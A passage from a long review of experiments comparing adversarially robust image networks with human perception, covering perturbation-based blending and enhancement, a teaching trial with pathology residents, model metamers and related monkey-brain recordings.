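The choice of picture for blending probably matters most. Yuan and colleagues measure change by the mean squared difference in grey levels. A human face and a monkey face typically differed by 6,500, but the closest of 250 monkey faces differed by only about 2,800. Their largest change, 800, was enough to go about halfway to that closest face. Going halfway from noise to the closest human face took only about 460, so the largest change produced a picture that was more face than noise, and it is unsurprising that people saw a face in it.

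By comparison, the target image made up less than a quarter of each MIT blend, so the MIT group tested blending rather weakly. If ImageNet photographs behaved like these faces, choosing the closest of 250 would shorten the distance between the two images by about a third, and a budget of 30 would allow a blend with about 35% target instead of 23%. That might have changed what some people reported seeing. Two faces are also much easier to blend than a dog and a crab, because their eyes and mouths are in roughly the same places, while the crab's legs would appear over the grass beside the dog.

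A budget of 30 corresponds to a mean squared difference of about 390. The best methods of Yuan and colleagues needed about 750 for human faces and 550 for monkey faces to succeed half the time, with only two answers to choose from. The robust guides reached 60% at 390 with nine answers. The pictures are too different for a strict comparison, but these results suggest that robust networks use a pixel budget unusually well. A direct test would compare a robust guide with closest-picture blending on the same photographs and budget.

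Yuan and colleagues also ran the upside-down control that the MIT study lacked, and tried blurring, noise and other kinds of damage. The most successful of these controls made people choose the target 14%, 31% and 18% of the time in the three directions, far below the best targeted methods. Damage alone therefore can't explain people's choices in this experiment.

### Perhaps nobody is mistaken

If a perturbation adds claws and a shell to a photograph of a dog, a person who reports a crab may be right. That answer counts as an error only because the image began as a photograph of a dog, which the participant can't know. On this view, the MIT group has found an efficient way to draw crabs and hasn't fooled anyone.

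Bartoldson and colleagues take much the same view of their invalid images and propose dropping them from the benchmark. Doing so raised their network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and their estimate of human accuracy from about 90% to 96%. (The human figures assume that people would get every image right that the network got right.)

An *invariance-based* adversarial example changes an image's true label, as judged by people, without changing the network's answer. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. In 2020, researchers built such images against highly robust networks, including some with a mathematical proof that no change of that size could alter their answer. The proofs held, but the networks were wrong about these images because they kept their original answers after the true label had changed. The researchers also argued that defences against ordinary adversarial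 examples can make networks more vulnerable to invariance-based ones. Gaziv and colleagues cite this work as an exception to the idea that people tolerate every small change.

The MIT images are a third case, in which the guide and the people both change their answer. Here too, a small L2 norm for the change doesn't guarantee that the picture still shows the same thing. If the picture no longer does, there is no reason to call the changed answer a mistake, whether it comes from a network or a person.

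I think the reply to this objection is mostly successful.

The finding concerns how little a picture must change for people to see a crab, and which networks can find that change. It does not depend on people being wrong to see one. The networks that guided the changes differed only in their training. Both the standard and the robust network classified their own altered pictures as crabs, but only the robust network's changes looked like a crab to people. The objection that the robust network simply drew a crab relies on this result, since a robust network can draw a crab only if it responds to something that people also take for a crab.

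The reply involves a large concession. The preprint's introduction describes people's sensitivity to these changes as "bugs" in visual processing. That description is hard to defend if the picture really does contain a crab, because seeing a crab that someone has drawn is normal vision. The study also didn't give a skilled artist the same photograph and the same limit on how much to change it, so a person might do as well by hand.

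### Do the same changes work on everyone?

Like the disruption rate, the 60% is an average over images and people, so it can't show whether the same images convince everyone.

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly studied differences between observers, mostly with handwritten digits. They generated images that two networks classify differently, for example one as a 3 and the other as a 7. To keep the images looking like handwriting, they used a diffusion model, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise, and steered each step with the two networks. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 116,715 responses from 246 people to 19,943 images, or about six per image. People often disagreed about the images too, and their answers were clearly divided on more than half of them.

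When people give different answers about an image, they may see it differently, or each person's answers may vary from one try to the next. To test this, Wei and colleagues trained networks further on everyone's answers, which improved predictions by about 20 percentage points. Extra training on one person's answers added about 5 more, and it helped for 241 of the 246 people. So there are stable personal differences even in reading digits, but most of the improvement came from patterns common to the group.

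They then tried to use those differences to make two people see different digits in the same image. Eighteen people each classified 500 images in the laboratory, and the researchers tuned a network to each person's answers. For each of 18 pairs of participants, they generated about 180 new images, with a different digit intended for each person. The share of images for which one person chose one of the intended digits and the other person chose the other was only about 3 percentage points higher than in the first round. When this did happen, though, each person chose the digit intended for them about 12 points more often.

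Wei and colleagues repeated the prediction part with natural images in the same nine animal categories as the MIT study, and tuning to individuals again improved the predictions. The images came from a diffusion model and were chosen to be ambiguous, so the results don't show how often people disagree about a photograph altered with a robust network. But they make it likely that some of the 40% who missed the target in the MIT experiment saw a different animal in the same picture, rather than guessing or not paying attention.

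## Making images easier to recognise and learn

The disruption results could mean that perturbations made with robust networks only damage the picture. Damage can't help people recognise a picture, so finding that the perturbations can also make people more accurate would rule out this explanation. Morgan Talbot, Gabriel Kreiman, James DiCarlo and Guy Gaziv tested this in *L-WISE* (Logit-Weighted Image Selection and Enhancement). They altered photographs toward the category each already showed, then used the same technique to teach people unfamiliar categories.

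### The score for the true category

The method estimates how hard a picture would be for people using a single number, the network's score for the correct label before the scores are converted to probabilities. This score, called a logit, is high when the picture contains plenty of what the network uses as evidence for that label.

To check the estimate, they had 62 people sort photographs into 16 kinds of animal. Each photograph appeared for only 17 milliseconds, so mistakes were common. The logit, taken from a robust ResNet-50 with a training budget of 3, predicted whether a person would answer correctly with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.72. If one correct and one wrong response are picked at random, the photograph behind the correct response has the higher logit 72% of the time. Chance would give 50%. No score based only on the photograph could reach 100%, because some people answer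 correctly and others wrongly for the same photograph, which has the same score in both cases.

The robust logit alone predicted human errors better than several earlier difficulty measures combined, including how soon in training a network first gets an image right and how small a perturbation changes its answer. A standard network's logit predicted them much less well. General accuracy seemed to matter less than robustness, since the robust logit stopped getting better at predicting human errors well before the network had finished learning to classify. The relationship also held for unaltered photographs alone, so it isn't a side effect of perturbing the images.

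### Raising the score

To enhance a picture, the algorithm looks for the perturbation, within a pixel budget ε, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

z(y) − α × (average of z(c) over the other categories c)

Here z(y) is the altered picture's logit for the true category y, and z(c) is its logit for another category. For the animal photographs, the group set α to 0, so the algorithm only raised the true category's score. For the look-alike categories in the learning experiments, they set α to 1, so it also lowered the other categories' scores. The search uses projected gradient steps, as it does for disruptions, with 40 steps of size 0.5 for a budget of 20.

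Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo had used the cross-entropy loss for their disruptions. Once a network is confident of the right answer, that loss is almost zero and can barely fall further, but a logit can keep rising. In a side experiment with 20 people and a budget of 10, raising the logit improved human accuracy more than lowering the loss did.

People classified 75% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Accuracy rose as the budget increased through 5, 10 and 15, and reached 84% at 20, with signs of levelling off. At 20, people made over a third fewer mistakes than they did on the unaltered photographs. The gains were larger for photographs that started with a low logit.

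Ordinary image enhancement had no significant effect on accuracy. The methods tested were two standard algorithms that adjust contrast and lighting, and the "Auto" button in Adobe's Lightroom. They changed the pictures by average L2 distances of 26, 43 and 106, all more than the largest budget given to the robust network. Perturbations from a standard network at a budget of 20 had a negligible effect too. As with disruption, training the robust network with a budget of 3 worked better than with 1 or 10. A robust vision transformer, which has a quite different design from the ResNet-50, helped people about as much, so the effect isn't limited to one design.

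These results show that robust perturbations do not always impair people's perception. It is less clear how the perturbations help, because the algorithm is given the right answer and can add things that were not in the original image. In one photograph of an antelope, it added something like a second antelope in the foreground. In another, it blurred or nearly erased the buffalo standing behind the antelope. Someone who presses "antelope" is marked correct whether they recognised the original animal or the addition, a difference that would matter a great deal to a teacher.

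### Learning from enhanced pictures

A stricter test is to train people on enhanced pictures and then measure how well they recognise unaltered ones. If the enhancement mostly adds misleading features, learners should gain nothing from it or even do worse.

The group ran three such experiments online, with about 30 people in most conditions and about 60 in some control groups. In one, participants had to tell apart four similar species of moth. In another, they had to tell apart four kinds of skin lesion (benign mole, melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and benign keratosis) in close-up photographs. In the third, they had to tell apart two kinds of colon polyp, one benign and one pre-cancerous, in microscope images. In the four-way tasks, each category had a random Greek name, such as "Ajax" or "Leda", so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge of, for example, melanomas.

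Training consisted of eight blocks of 16 pictures, and people were told the correct answer after each picture. For the *L-WISE* group, the first block used only the easiest tenth of the pictures, as ranked by the logit, enhanced with a budget of 8. Each later block included harder pictures, and the budget was halved each time. By the last two blocks, the pictures were unaltered and came from the full range of difficulty. The average change was only about 5 grey levels at a budget of 8 and was below one from the fourth block onward, so nearly all the visible enhancement came in the first 48 pictures. The control group saw random, unaltered pictures throughout. Everyone then took a test of 40 random, unaltered pictures without feedback.

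The main reported improvement, 33% to 72%, is in accuracy *above chance*. On the moths, the control group scored 47% and the *L-WISE* group 60%. Guessing would give 25%, so the margin over guessing rose from 22 points to 35, or by 58% before rounding. On skin lesions, the scores were 38% and 47%, and the margin rose by 72%. On colon tissue, where guessing gives 50%, the scores were about 64% and 68%, and the margin rose by 33%. Accuracy itself therefore improved by about 13, 9 and 4 percentage points. The *L-WISE* groups also finished training 20% to 23% sooner, although they saw the same number of pictures.

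### Was it the enhancement or the easy pictures?

*L-WISE* makes two changes, only one of which involves perturbations, so the researchers tested each separately on the moths and skin lesions. They also shuffled the training images from the first six blocks to see whether the order mattered.

| Training pictures | Moths, test accuracy | Skin lesions, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered (control) | 47% | 38% |
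| Enhanced, strongest first | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Easier selection, easiest first | 49% | 44% |
| Easier selection, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced and easier selection (*L-WISE*) | 60% | 47% |

Enhancement alone produced most of the gain in both tasks. This result matters most for comparing networks with people, because it shows that learners took something from the altered pictures that was also present in real ones. When the enhanced pictures were shown in shuffled order, the benefit shrank, and for skin lesions it was no longer significant.

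An easier selection of unaltered pictures did about as well, and the combination was not significantly more accurate than the better version of either part. Both parts may help in much the same way, by giving beginners clear examples. Surprisingly, showing the selected pictures in order from easy to hard didn't help. On the moths, people learned significantly more when the order was shuffled, so the benefit probably came from seeing easier pictures overall.

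No group learned from pictures enhanced with a standard network, so the learning experiments don't show directly that the network used for enhancement has to be robust. It probably does, since standard-network perturbations didn't improve recognition in the animal experiment.

### Enhancement that taught too much

Stronger enhancement can backfire. In an early pilot with skin lesions, the budget started at 20 and fell steadily. Learners did well while the pictures were enhanced, but their accuracy dropped suddenly when the enhancement stopped, and on the test they were not significantly better than the control group. The researchers suspect that the learners had learned exaggerated features and couldn't find the subtler versions in real photographs. Starting the budget at 8 and halving it fixed the problem.

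High budgets also make pictures within a category look alike. Strongly enhanced benign moles tend to become smooth, uniform blobs. This brings out a real difference from melanomas, which are often irregular, but it hides how varied benign moles are. The training photographs mostly show pale skin, so raising the melanoma score may also push a picture toward the way melanoma looks on pale skin. A trainee who learns that appearance could miss the disease in patients with darker skin.

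### A trial with trainee pathologists

*Emulating and Enhancing Human Visual Perception and Learning with Image-Computable Models* (Talbot, 2026) is the main follow-up, a doctoral thesis that includes a randomised trial with 147 first-year pathology residents in the United States. The residents practised classifying prostate tissue as benign or malignant, and breast tissue as benign, atypical or malignant. Half had ordinary practice with feedback. The other half saw easier cases first, and after they answered each case, the feedback screen showed an enhanced version of it, with a button to switch back to the original.

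| Time of test | Prostate, ordinary practice | Prostate, assisted | Breast, ordinary practice | Breast, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after training | 69.7% | 74.3% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| Two to three weeks later | 66.4% | 68.9% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| About two months later | 61.8% | 66.5% | 56.9% | 58.7% |

Of the four main comparisons, only prostate immediately after training and breast two to three weeks later were significant. The two-month row is not a fair comparison because the assisted group had an extra training session in between. Talbot speculates that assistance made the prostate task too easy for lasting learning but brought the harder breast task down to a useful level of difficulty. A simpler reading is that the benefit is real but modest and the measurements are noisy, since all the differences are in the same direction.

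The clearer evidence on enhancement comes from a companion experiment in which 446 people with no medical training did the prostate task. It tested enhanced feedback and an easier selection of cases, separately and together. The control group scored 56.9%. People scored 61.0% with enhanced feedback and randomly selected cases, 63.1% with the easier selection and no enhancement, and 63.8% with both. All three groups scored significantly higher than the control group.

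Enhancement helped with hard cases and selection with easy ones. Talbot estimated that, on test cases one standard deviation harder than average, accuracy was 40.0% in the control group and 48.8% in the group with enhancement alone. On easy cases those two groups were almost equal, while the easier selection improved accuracy by about 8 points. The analysis is slightly biased because it used the control group's own errors to identify hard cases, so any unlucky guesses made that group look worse on them. With 107 people in the control group, this bias could plausibly explain about 1 point of the 8.8-point difference on hard cases.

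When learners got both enhancement and an easier selection of training pictures, the gain on hard cases largely disappeared. The selection left out the hardest 40% of pictures, so these learners never saw the cases that enhancement seems to help with most. The residents' training had the same restriction, so the trial may have underestimated how much enhancement can help them.

Talbot's algorithm also sometimes invented anatomy. When it took 40 small steps, it sometimes replaced cells with a structure resembling a corpus amylaceum (a small, rounded deposit found in prostate glands) or altered the openings inside glands. Each step responds to what earlier steps have added, so a faint pattern can grow into an object. For the trial, Talbot instead took one large step along the gradient of the original picture and scaled it back to a budget of 20. This seemed mainly to strengthen existing patterns,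 though it also caused some odd changes in colour. Of the residents, 26% trusted the enhancements to be accurate, 25% did not, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Many asked for arrows or a short explanation of what to look for.

A third experiment in the thesis did not alter the images. Talbot built a simple simulated learner on top of a robust network's features and searched for a sequence of 96 skin-lesion photographs that taught it well. People trained on that sequence scored 43.9% on new photographs, against 36.8% for people trained on random sequences. The search also tended to pick photographs with high logits, although difficulty was not one of its criteria. Talbot tested only one optimised sequence on people, so the method's reliability is still unclear.

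### Other uses, and misuse

This method suits teaching because the teacher already knows the right label. If a hospital used it to help diagnose new scans, with the network's own guess as the label, every wrong guess would make the scan look more like the wrong disease. A doctor who used the enhanced scan to check that guess would be relying on evidence the network had altered.

Deliberate misuse would take little extra work, because the same procedure lowers the true category's score when its sign is flipped. *L-WISE* included pictures made this way as a check in its animal experiment. Its ethics statement focuses on patient safety and biased training data and doesn't discuss covert manipulation. Google DeepMind (2024) came closer to this concern, writing that the subtle effect of adversarial images on people raises critical questions for AI safety and security research.

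The evidence that these perturbations influence people comes from experiments in which volunteers chose labels for images of animals, tissue and similar subjects. The experiments didn't test whether perturbations can change what someone buys or believes, which would be a much bigger claim. They also don't show whether anyone has tried the technique on an unsuspecting audience, or whether it would achieve anything there that ordinary photo editing can't.

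## Model metamers: images and sounds a network treats as the same

Perturbation experiments compare the *sensitivity* of networks and people, meaning the changes they respond to, by testing whether a change that alters a network's output also affects people. The reverse experiment compares their *invariance*, meaning the changes they don't respond to. Researchers make an image that has quite different pixels from a photograph but produces nearly the same activity inside the network, and then test whether people still recognise the object.

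A network can pass one test and fail the other if it shares people's sensitivity to a feature but not their invariances. Suppose a network tells zebras from horses only by their stripes. A perturbation can change its answer from horse to zebra only by adding stripes to the horse, and people will then report a zebra too. But the network would also call a striped curtain a zebra, which no person would do.

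Suppose a network's first stage copies every pixel exactly and its last stage gives great weight to a faint pattern of noise. Only the photograph itself produces the same activity in the first stage, so people will always recognise it. But a little noise is enough to change the network's answer. The network therefore passes the second test at its first stage, although it fails the first test badly.

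The second test also covers far more of pixel space. At its last stage before the category scores, ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 values of an image to 2,048 numbers. Any photograph therefore has at least 148,480 independent directions in which a very small step leaves those numbers almost unchanged. An attack that follows the gradient gives no information about these directions. Any system that sorts images into categories has to discard some information, and the question is whether networks and people discard the same information.

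Adversarial training could have made matters worse, since it teaches a network to ignore changes. In the work on invariance-based adversarial examples described earlier, robust networks kept their answer after the object had changed for people. That paper, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), also proved that classifiers can become too invariant because standard datasets contain features that predict the label but are overly robust. A network that relies on such a feature can miss a change that matters to people.

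### Making a metamer

The word "metamer" comes from the study of perception. In the classic case, colour vision, two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because they have the same effect on the eye's three types of colour sensor. A model metamer is a synthetic image or sound that produces nearly the same activity as a natural one at a chosen stage of a network.

The main study is by Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They first ran a photograph through a network and recorded the activity A at one stage. Then they took an image of random noise, whose activity at that stage is A′, and changed its pixels by gradient descent to reduce the relative difference

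‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

The network's parameters stayed fixed, as they do in an attack. The search took 24,000 steps, with a maximum step length that started at 1 and halved every 3,000 steps. It set no limit on pixel changes, so the result could differ from the photograph by any amount as long as the network still treated the two as the same.

Each stage of these networks receives only the output of earlier stages. Two images that produce exactly the same activity at one stage therefore match at every later stage, including the final answer, though they may differ at earlier ones. This means that invariance never decreases from one stage to the next, and the stage at which people stop recognising the metamers shows roughly where a network starts to discard information that people need.

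The search never reaches a perfect match, so the group had to decide what was close enough. They used three measures of similarity to compare the network's activity for each metamer with its activity for the original photograph, and did the same for a million random pairs of training images. They kept a metamer only if it matched its original better than the random pairs matched each other on all three measures, and if the network put the metamer and the original in the same category.

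For the human test, the group made metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle, bottle and clock.

Each participant saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Each experiment had about 20 participants, all of whom got at least 15 of 16 very easy check trials right.

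The sound experiments worked the same way. The group made metamers of two-second speech clips and asked people to type the word in the middle of each clip. There were 793 possible words, so a random guess would be right about once in 800 trials.

The classic test for a metamer is whether people can tell it from the original. Feather and colleagues chose an easier test, whether people can name the metamer, because people may notice differences that have nothing to do with naming the object, and most of these networks learned only a single task. If people can't name a metamer, they could certainly tell it from the original, so a network that fails the easier test would also fail the classic one. Passing the easier test shows much less, because the pixel-copying network would pass it without recognising anything.

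### Standard networks

The group began with five standard image networks, which at the time ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a benchmark of how well networks predict brain recordings. Metamers from the early stages looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them easily. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last ones, although the networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many late-stage images looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no detectable pattern. Five more networks, trained on larger datasets, gave the same result, as did two speech networks.

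A poor match can't explain why people failed to recognise some metamers. The network's activity for a metamer and its original typically had a correlation close to 1, and the small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise. Other versions of the search didn't make metamers easier to recognise.

Two other explanations also failed. One was that training with labels causes the mismatch, since animals and children learn to see largely without them. Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by producing similar activity for different views of the same photograph, such as two croppings. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but people still recognised few from the late stages, which is surprising because the training explicitly rewards invariance.

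The other explanation was standard networks' tendency to rely more on surface texture than people do. Researchers can reduce this bias by training networks on photographs repainted in other styles, which keep an object's shape but change its texture. The metamers of two networks trained this way were no easier to recognise than those of ordinary networks.

### What adversarial training adds

People recognised the metamers of adversarially trained image networks significantly more often than those of matching standard networks. This held for all five robust networks the group tested, which covered two designs and several training budgets.

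The group also trained networks on random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones, to test whether any kind of alteration would be enough. These networks did not show the same improvement, so the direction of the perturbations matters, and not just their size or the variety they add to the training images.

Metamers from robust networks also look smoother, and people might find any smooth image easier to recognise. To test this, the group made metamers from a standard AlexNet, an older and smaller image network, while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels. People recognised these more often than metamers made without the penalty, but less often than those from a robust AlexNet. The penalty also conflicts with the purpose of the test, because it makes images look more natural regardless of what the network has learned. With the strongest penalty, only 2 of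 400 images met the group's criteria for a match at one early stage of the network.

In hearing, the researchers could apply adversarial training to either the raw sound wave or the cochleagram, a picture of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, which imitates the output of the inner ear. Training on perturbed sound waves made metamers significantly more recognisable in four of five networks. Training on perturbed cochleagrams worked better still, and random perturbations again failed to give the same benefit. If the same holds for vision, altering pixels may not be the best form of adversarial training for making a network resemble people.

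Even with these changes, people recognised late-stage metamers less often than natural images or sounds for every network tested. The image results also somewhat overstate how well people recognised the metamers, because a person who can make out only a vague shape can often choose correctly from 16 icons.

### Equally robust networks, different metamers

If robustness itself made metamers recognisable, the most robust networks should have the most recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, the rank correlation (ρ) between robustness and people's recognition of final-stage metamers was 0.73, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. But most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with adversarial training and those without.

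The group then looked only at adversarially trained networks, using 25 from RobustBench. These varied a good deal in both robustness and recognisability, but the correlation between the two was just 0.31, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.099). With 25 networks, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a fairly strong link remains possible. Still, the result shows that a network's robustness ranking is a poor guide to whether people will recognise its metamers.

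A comparison of two modified AlexNets shows this more directly. Many networks shrink their internal images by keeping, for example, every second value. Unless the network blurs the image first, fine patterns can turn into false coarse ones, just as a finely striped shirt can produce broad bands on television. LowpassAlexNet adds this blur. VOneAlexNet instead begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, and its designers added noise to the filters' responses during training. The two networks resisted attacks about equally well, and better than the standard AlexNet, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often than VOneAlexNet's. The difference was largest at intermediate stages and small at the last ones.

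In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2023), Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues also showed people synthetic images much like these metamers, and asked whether each looked more like the original photograph or the noise from which the search had started. For two networks with the same adversarial training on CIFAR-10, people chose the original 96% of the time with ResNet-18 but only 39% with VGG16, even though the networks had similar accuracy under attack (51% and 48%). VGG16 is not always worse, since people chose the original 96% of the time with a robust version trained on ImageNet.

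A network is robust if it gives the same answer to all images that look the same to people. It passes the metamer test if people give the same answer to all images that are the same to the network. A network can meet either requirement without meeting the other, so it is a substantive finding that adversarial training, which directly targets only the first, also brings networks closer to meeting the second.

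### Invariances peculiar to one network

The metamers that people still can't recognise could reflect invariances that all these networks share and people lack, or invariances peculiar to each network. To find out which, Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all the others.

Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, just as people had. They recognised metamers from robust networks much better. The group concluded that adversarial training removes some of a network's peculiar invariances. If the training had replaced them with new peculiar ones, other networks would not have recognised the metamers any better.

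People's recognition of the metamers correlated strongly with the average recognition by other networks, both across 219 stages of the image networks and across 144 stages of the sound networks. This is partly expected, because early-stage metamers look or sound like the original to everyone and many late-stage ones resemble noise. The comparison between standard and robust networks at the same late stages is therefore better evidence than the overall correlation. The correlation still lets researchers use other networks to screen for metamers that people are unlikely to recognise.

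If the problem comes from peculiarities of single networks, matching an image to several networks at once should reduce it. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this with sets of three or four networks in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. The search took ten steps to match one network before moving to the next, and cycled through the set for 40,000 steps in total.

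It worked well for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Other networks recognised about 42% of the late-stage metamers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. It worked less well for vision transformers, a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image from the first stage. Metamers from a set of robust transformers looked natural, but other networks often misclassified them, so a natural-looking image doesn't necessarily keep the original's category. Lukas and colleagues informally judged how the images looked to people and did not run a human experiment.

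People might have peculiar invariances of their own, in which case the mismatch could be normal for any two systems that recognise objects, rather than a special failing of networks. Feather and colleagues point out that nobody can test this directly, because making a metamer requires access to a system's internal activity. Their main argument against this possibility is that adversarial training and the blurring in LowpassAlexNet greatly reduced the peculiar invariances, so a recognition system doesn't have to have so many. This doesn't show that people have few. A 2026 experiment by Reznik and colleagues also found disagreements between networks and people that were partly specific to each network. They likewise leave open whether individual people have something similar.

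The brain may also avoid discarding information in the way these networks do. To recognise a word regardless of who says it, a system could discard everything about the speaker, or it could represent the word and the voice separately. Feather and colleagues suggest that separate representations would allow reliable recognition without the large sets of metamers found in networks, and that training on several tasks at once might encourage networks to form such representations.

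### How the search affects the verdict

A network has a vast number of metamers, and any search finds only a few. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample metamers evenly. Nanda and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the quantity the search minimised.

Their plain search matched only the network's activity. A second version also favoured smooth, natural-looking images. A third searched for images that matched the network's activity but differed as much as possible from the original, as measured by LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to people. These images are a kind of controversial stimulus, because they are chosen to match the original for the network but look different to people.

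The table gives the share of synthetic images that LPIPS rated as closer to the original photograph than to the starting noise:

| Network | Plain search | Search favouring natural-looking images | Search for images unlike the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| Standard ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 21% | 1% |
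| Robust ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 63% | 79% | Under 1% |
| Robust VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Under 1% | 41% | 1% |

The second search makes standard networks look more like people than they are, and it narrows the gap between the two robust CIFAR-10 networks from about 63 percentage points to 38. This helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether the late stages of standard networks resemble human vision. The choice of starting noise made no significant difference.

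The last column suggests that even robust networks have many metamers that people wouldn't recognise, and that a plain search rarely finds them. This needs some caution because the third search maximises the same kind of measure used to judge the result, so it may partly have found weaknesses in LPIPS. People judged only images from the plain search, and LPIPS was much too strict on those. For the robust ImageNet ResNet-50, people chose the original 99.5% of the time, compared with about 54% for LPIPS. Nanda and colleagues recommend the plain search for comparing networks because it doesn't bias the results either way.

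They also found that self-supervised learning can work well when combined with adversarial training. Of the ResNet-18s they trained on CIFAR-10, one trained with self-supervision and adversarial perturbations had the most human-like invariances in the early and middle parts of training, ahead of the best robust network trained with labels. So the poor results of self-supervised networks in the metamer study were not necessarily caused by learning without labels.

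Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for the limits of a network's invariance. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, keeps the response of one unit, such as the one for "cup", roughly constant while moving the image's activity at an earlier stage as far as possible from that of a reference image. When they applied it to the pixels, the resulting images had an average L2 distance of 271 from the reference, about twice the typical distance between two photographs. The unit's response fell by about a third, so the invariance was only approximate.

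They asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories. As with metamers, images from a robust ResNet-50 were easier to recognise than those from a standard one. But this advantage was largest when the method changed the pixels and shrank when it changed activity at deeper stages, because the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier.

This pattern differs from the one for metamers, though the methods differ too. A metamer has to match all the activity at a stage, which keeps it fairly close to the original as the network represents it, while Stretch-and-Squeeze fixes only one unit and pushes everything else away from the original. It also builds its images with a generator trained on natural pictures, which probably makes the standard network's images easier to recognise. The result suggests that L2 adversarial training helps more with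 simple invariances, such as to brightness and contrast, than with abstract ones, such as to an object's pose. Other robust networks recognised the images from a network trained with an L∞ budget about as well or better at deeper stages, but Tausani and colleagues did not report testing these images on people.

### Metamers in the corner of the eye

People can recognize many metamers of robust networks, but they can easily tell them from the originals when looking straight at them. This becomes harder towards the edge of the visual field, where vision keeps a scene's general layout and local textures but loses much of their exact arrangement. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) asked whether robust networks discard similar information.

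They made images that matched photographs at the second-to-last stage of a standard and a robust ResNet-50. For comparison, they used texforms, images from an established model of peripheral vision that scrambles texture within small regions. Twelve participants looked at the centre of a screen while images appeared to one side for a tenth of a second. In one task, participants saw three images in turn and picked the odd one out. In the other, they saw one image in the centre and then chose which of two at the sides matched it.

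People could tell the standard network's images from the originals almost perfectly at every distance from the centre. With the robust network's images, performance fell steadily with distance and was close to guessing at a little over 30 degrees, about the width of three fists held at arm's length. Performance on texforms fell similarly.

Poor eyesight at the edge of the visual field can't be the whole explanation, since people still spotted the standard network's images there. Harrington and Deza tuned the texforms to be about as distorted as the robust images, so some similarity between the two is expected. The match in how quickly performance fell with distance from the center of gaze is more informative, because they did not tune that. But any method that preserves layout and local texture might give a similar curve, and the experiment doesn't show that robust networks and peripheral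 vision do the same calculation. The study also did not test the conjecture that peripheral vision helps make people robust to adversarial perturbations.

### Searching with human feedback

All these experiments first find images that are equivalent for a network and then show them to people. The most recent method, multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration, uses people's answers to guide the search. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) change a photograph step by step to find how much it can change before people notice.

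Choosing the directions still requires a network. The researchers used an early, a middle and a late stage of a robust ResNet-50 with a training budget of 3. For each stage, they recorded which filters tend to be active together, regardless of where in the image. They then used a statistical method to split the variation among 1,000 photographs into independent components, and kept the three that explained the most. Moving a photograph along one of these components mainly changes the aspect of texture that the component captures.

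In each trial, a participant saw the original and the changed image one after the other, then a third image identical to one of them, and said which it matched. The program made the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after one mistake. This settles at the size of change that people detect about 71% of the time. Eight people each completed 1,350 trials, with images at 4, 8 or 12 degrees from the centre of vision.

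The changes had to be much larger at the early stage. At 4 degrees, the average threshold was about 51 units for the early stage, 0.5 for the middle one and 0.17 for the late one, where one unit is the standard deviation of a component across photographs. These units aren't directly comparable between stages, so the group also used contrast and three automatic similarity measures to compare the images at threshold with the originals. By all four measures, the early-stage images differed most. Kamao and colleagues concluded that the early stage matches human vision less well than the later ones.

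This result is compatible with the earlier finding that metamers become less recognisable at later stages, because MAME, despite its name, mainly measures sensitivity. A small step along one of its components changes the network's activity, so the image almost immediately stops being a metamer for the network. The experiment measures how much further the image must change before people notice. An early stage can preserve almost all the information in an image, which makes its metamers easy to recognise, and still respond to many changes that people don't see.

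A plausible reason for the low human sensitivity is that the early filters of ResNet-50 cover only 7 by 7 pixels and miss coarse variations in brightness. But Kamao and colleagues tested only three components per stage, all away from the centre of vision, and derived them from photographs in general. They note that sensitivity at early stages may depend more on the particular image, so components chosen separately for each photograph might match people better.

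## Recordings from monkey and human brains

Recordings from the visual areas that identify objects can help show whether an altered image changed activity there, or whether people saw something unclear and reasoned their way to an answer. People's reports of which category they saw can't show where in the brain the alteration took effect. The recordings also test how well robust networks predict neurons' responses to altered images.

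### The inferior temporal cortex and how to model it

Most of these recordings come from macaque monkeys. Visual signals enter the cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1) and pass through a chain of areas called the ventral stream, which in monkeys ends at the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex for Core* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) attributes primates' ability to recognise objects at a glance to activity in IT. Many IT neurons fire more for some kinds of object than for others, such as faces or hands. An implanted electrode usually picks up several neighbouring neurons at once, so researchers speak of recording "sites".

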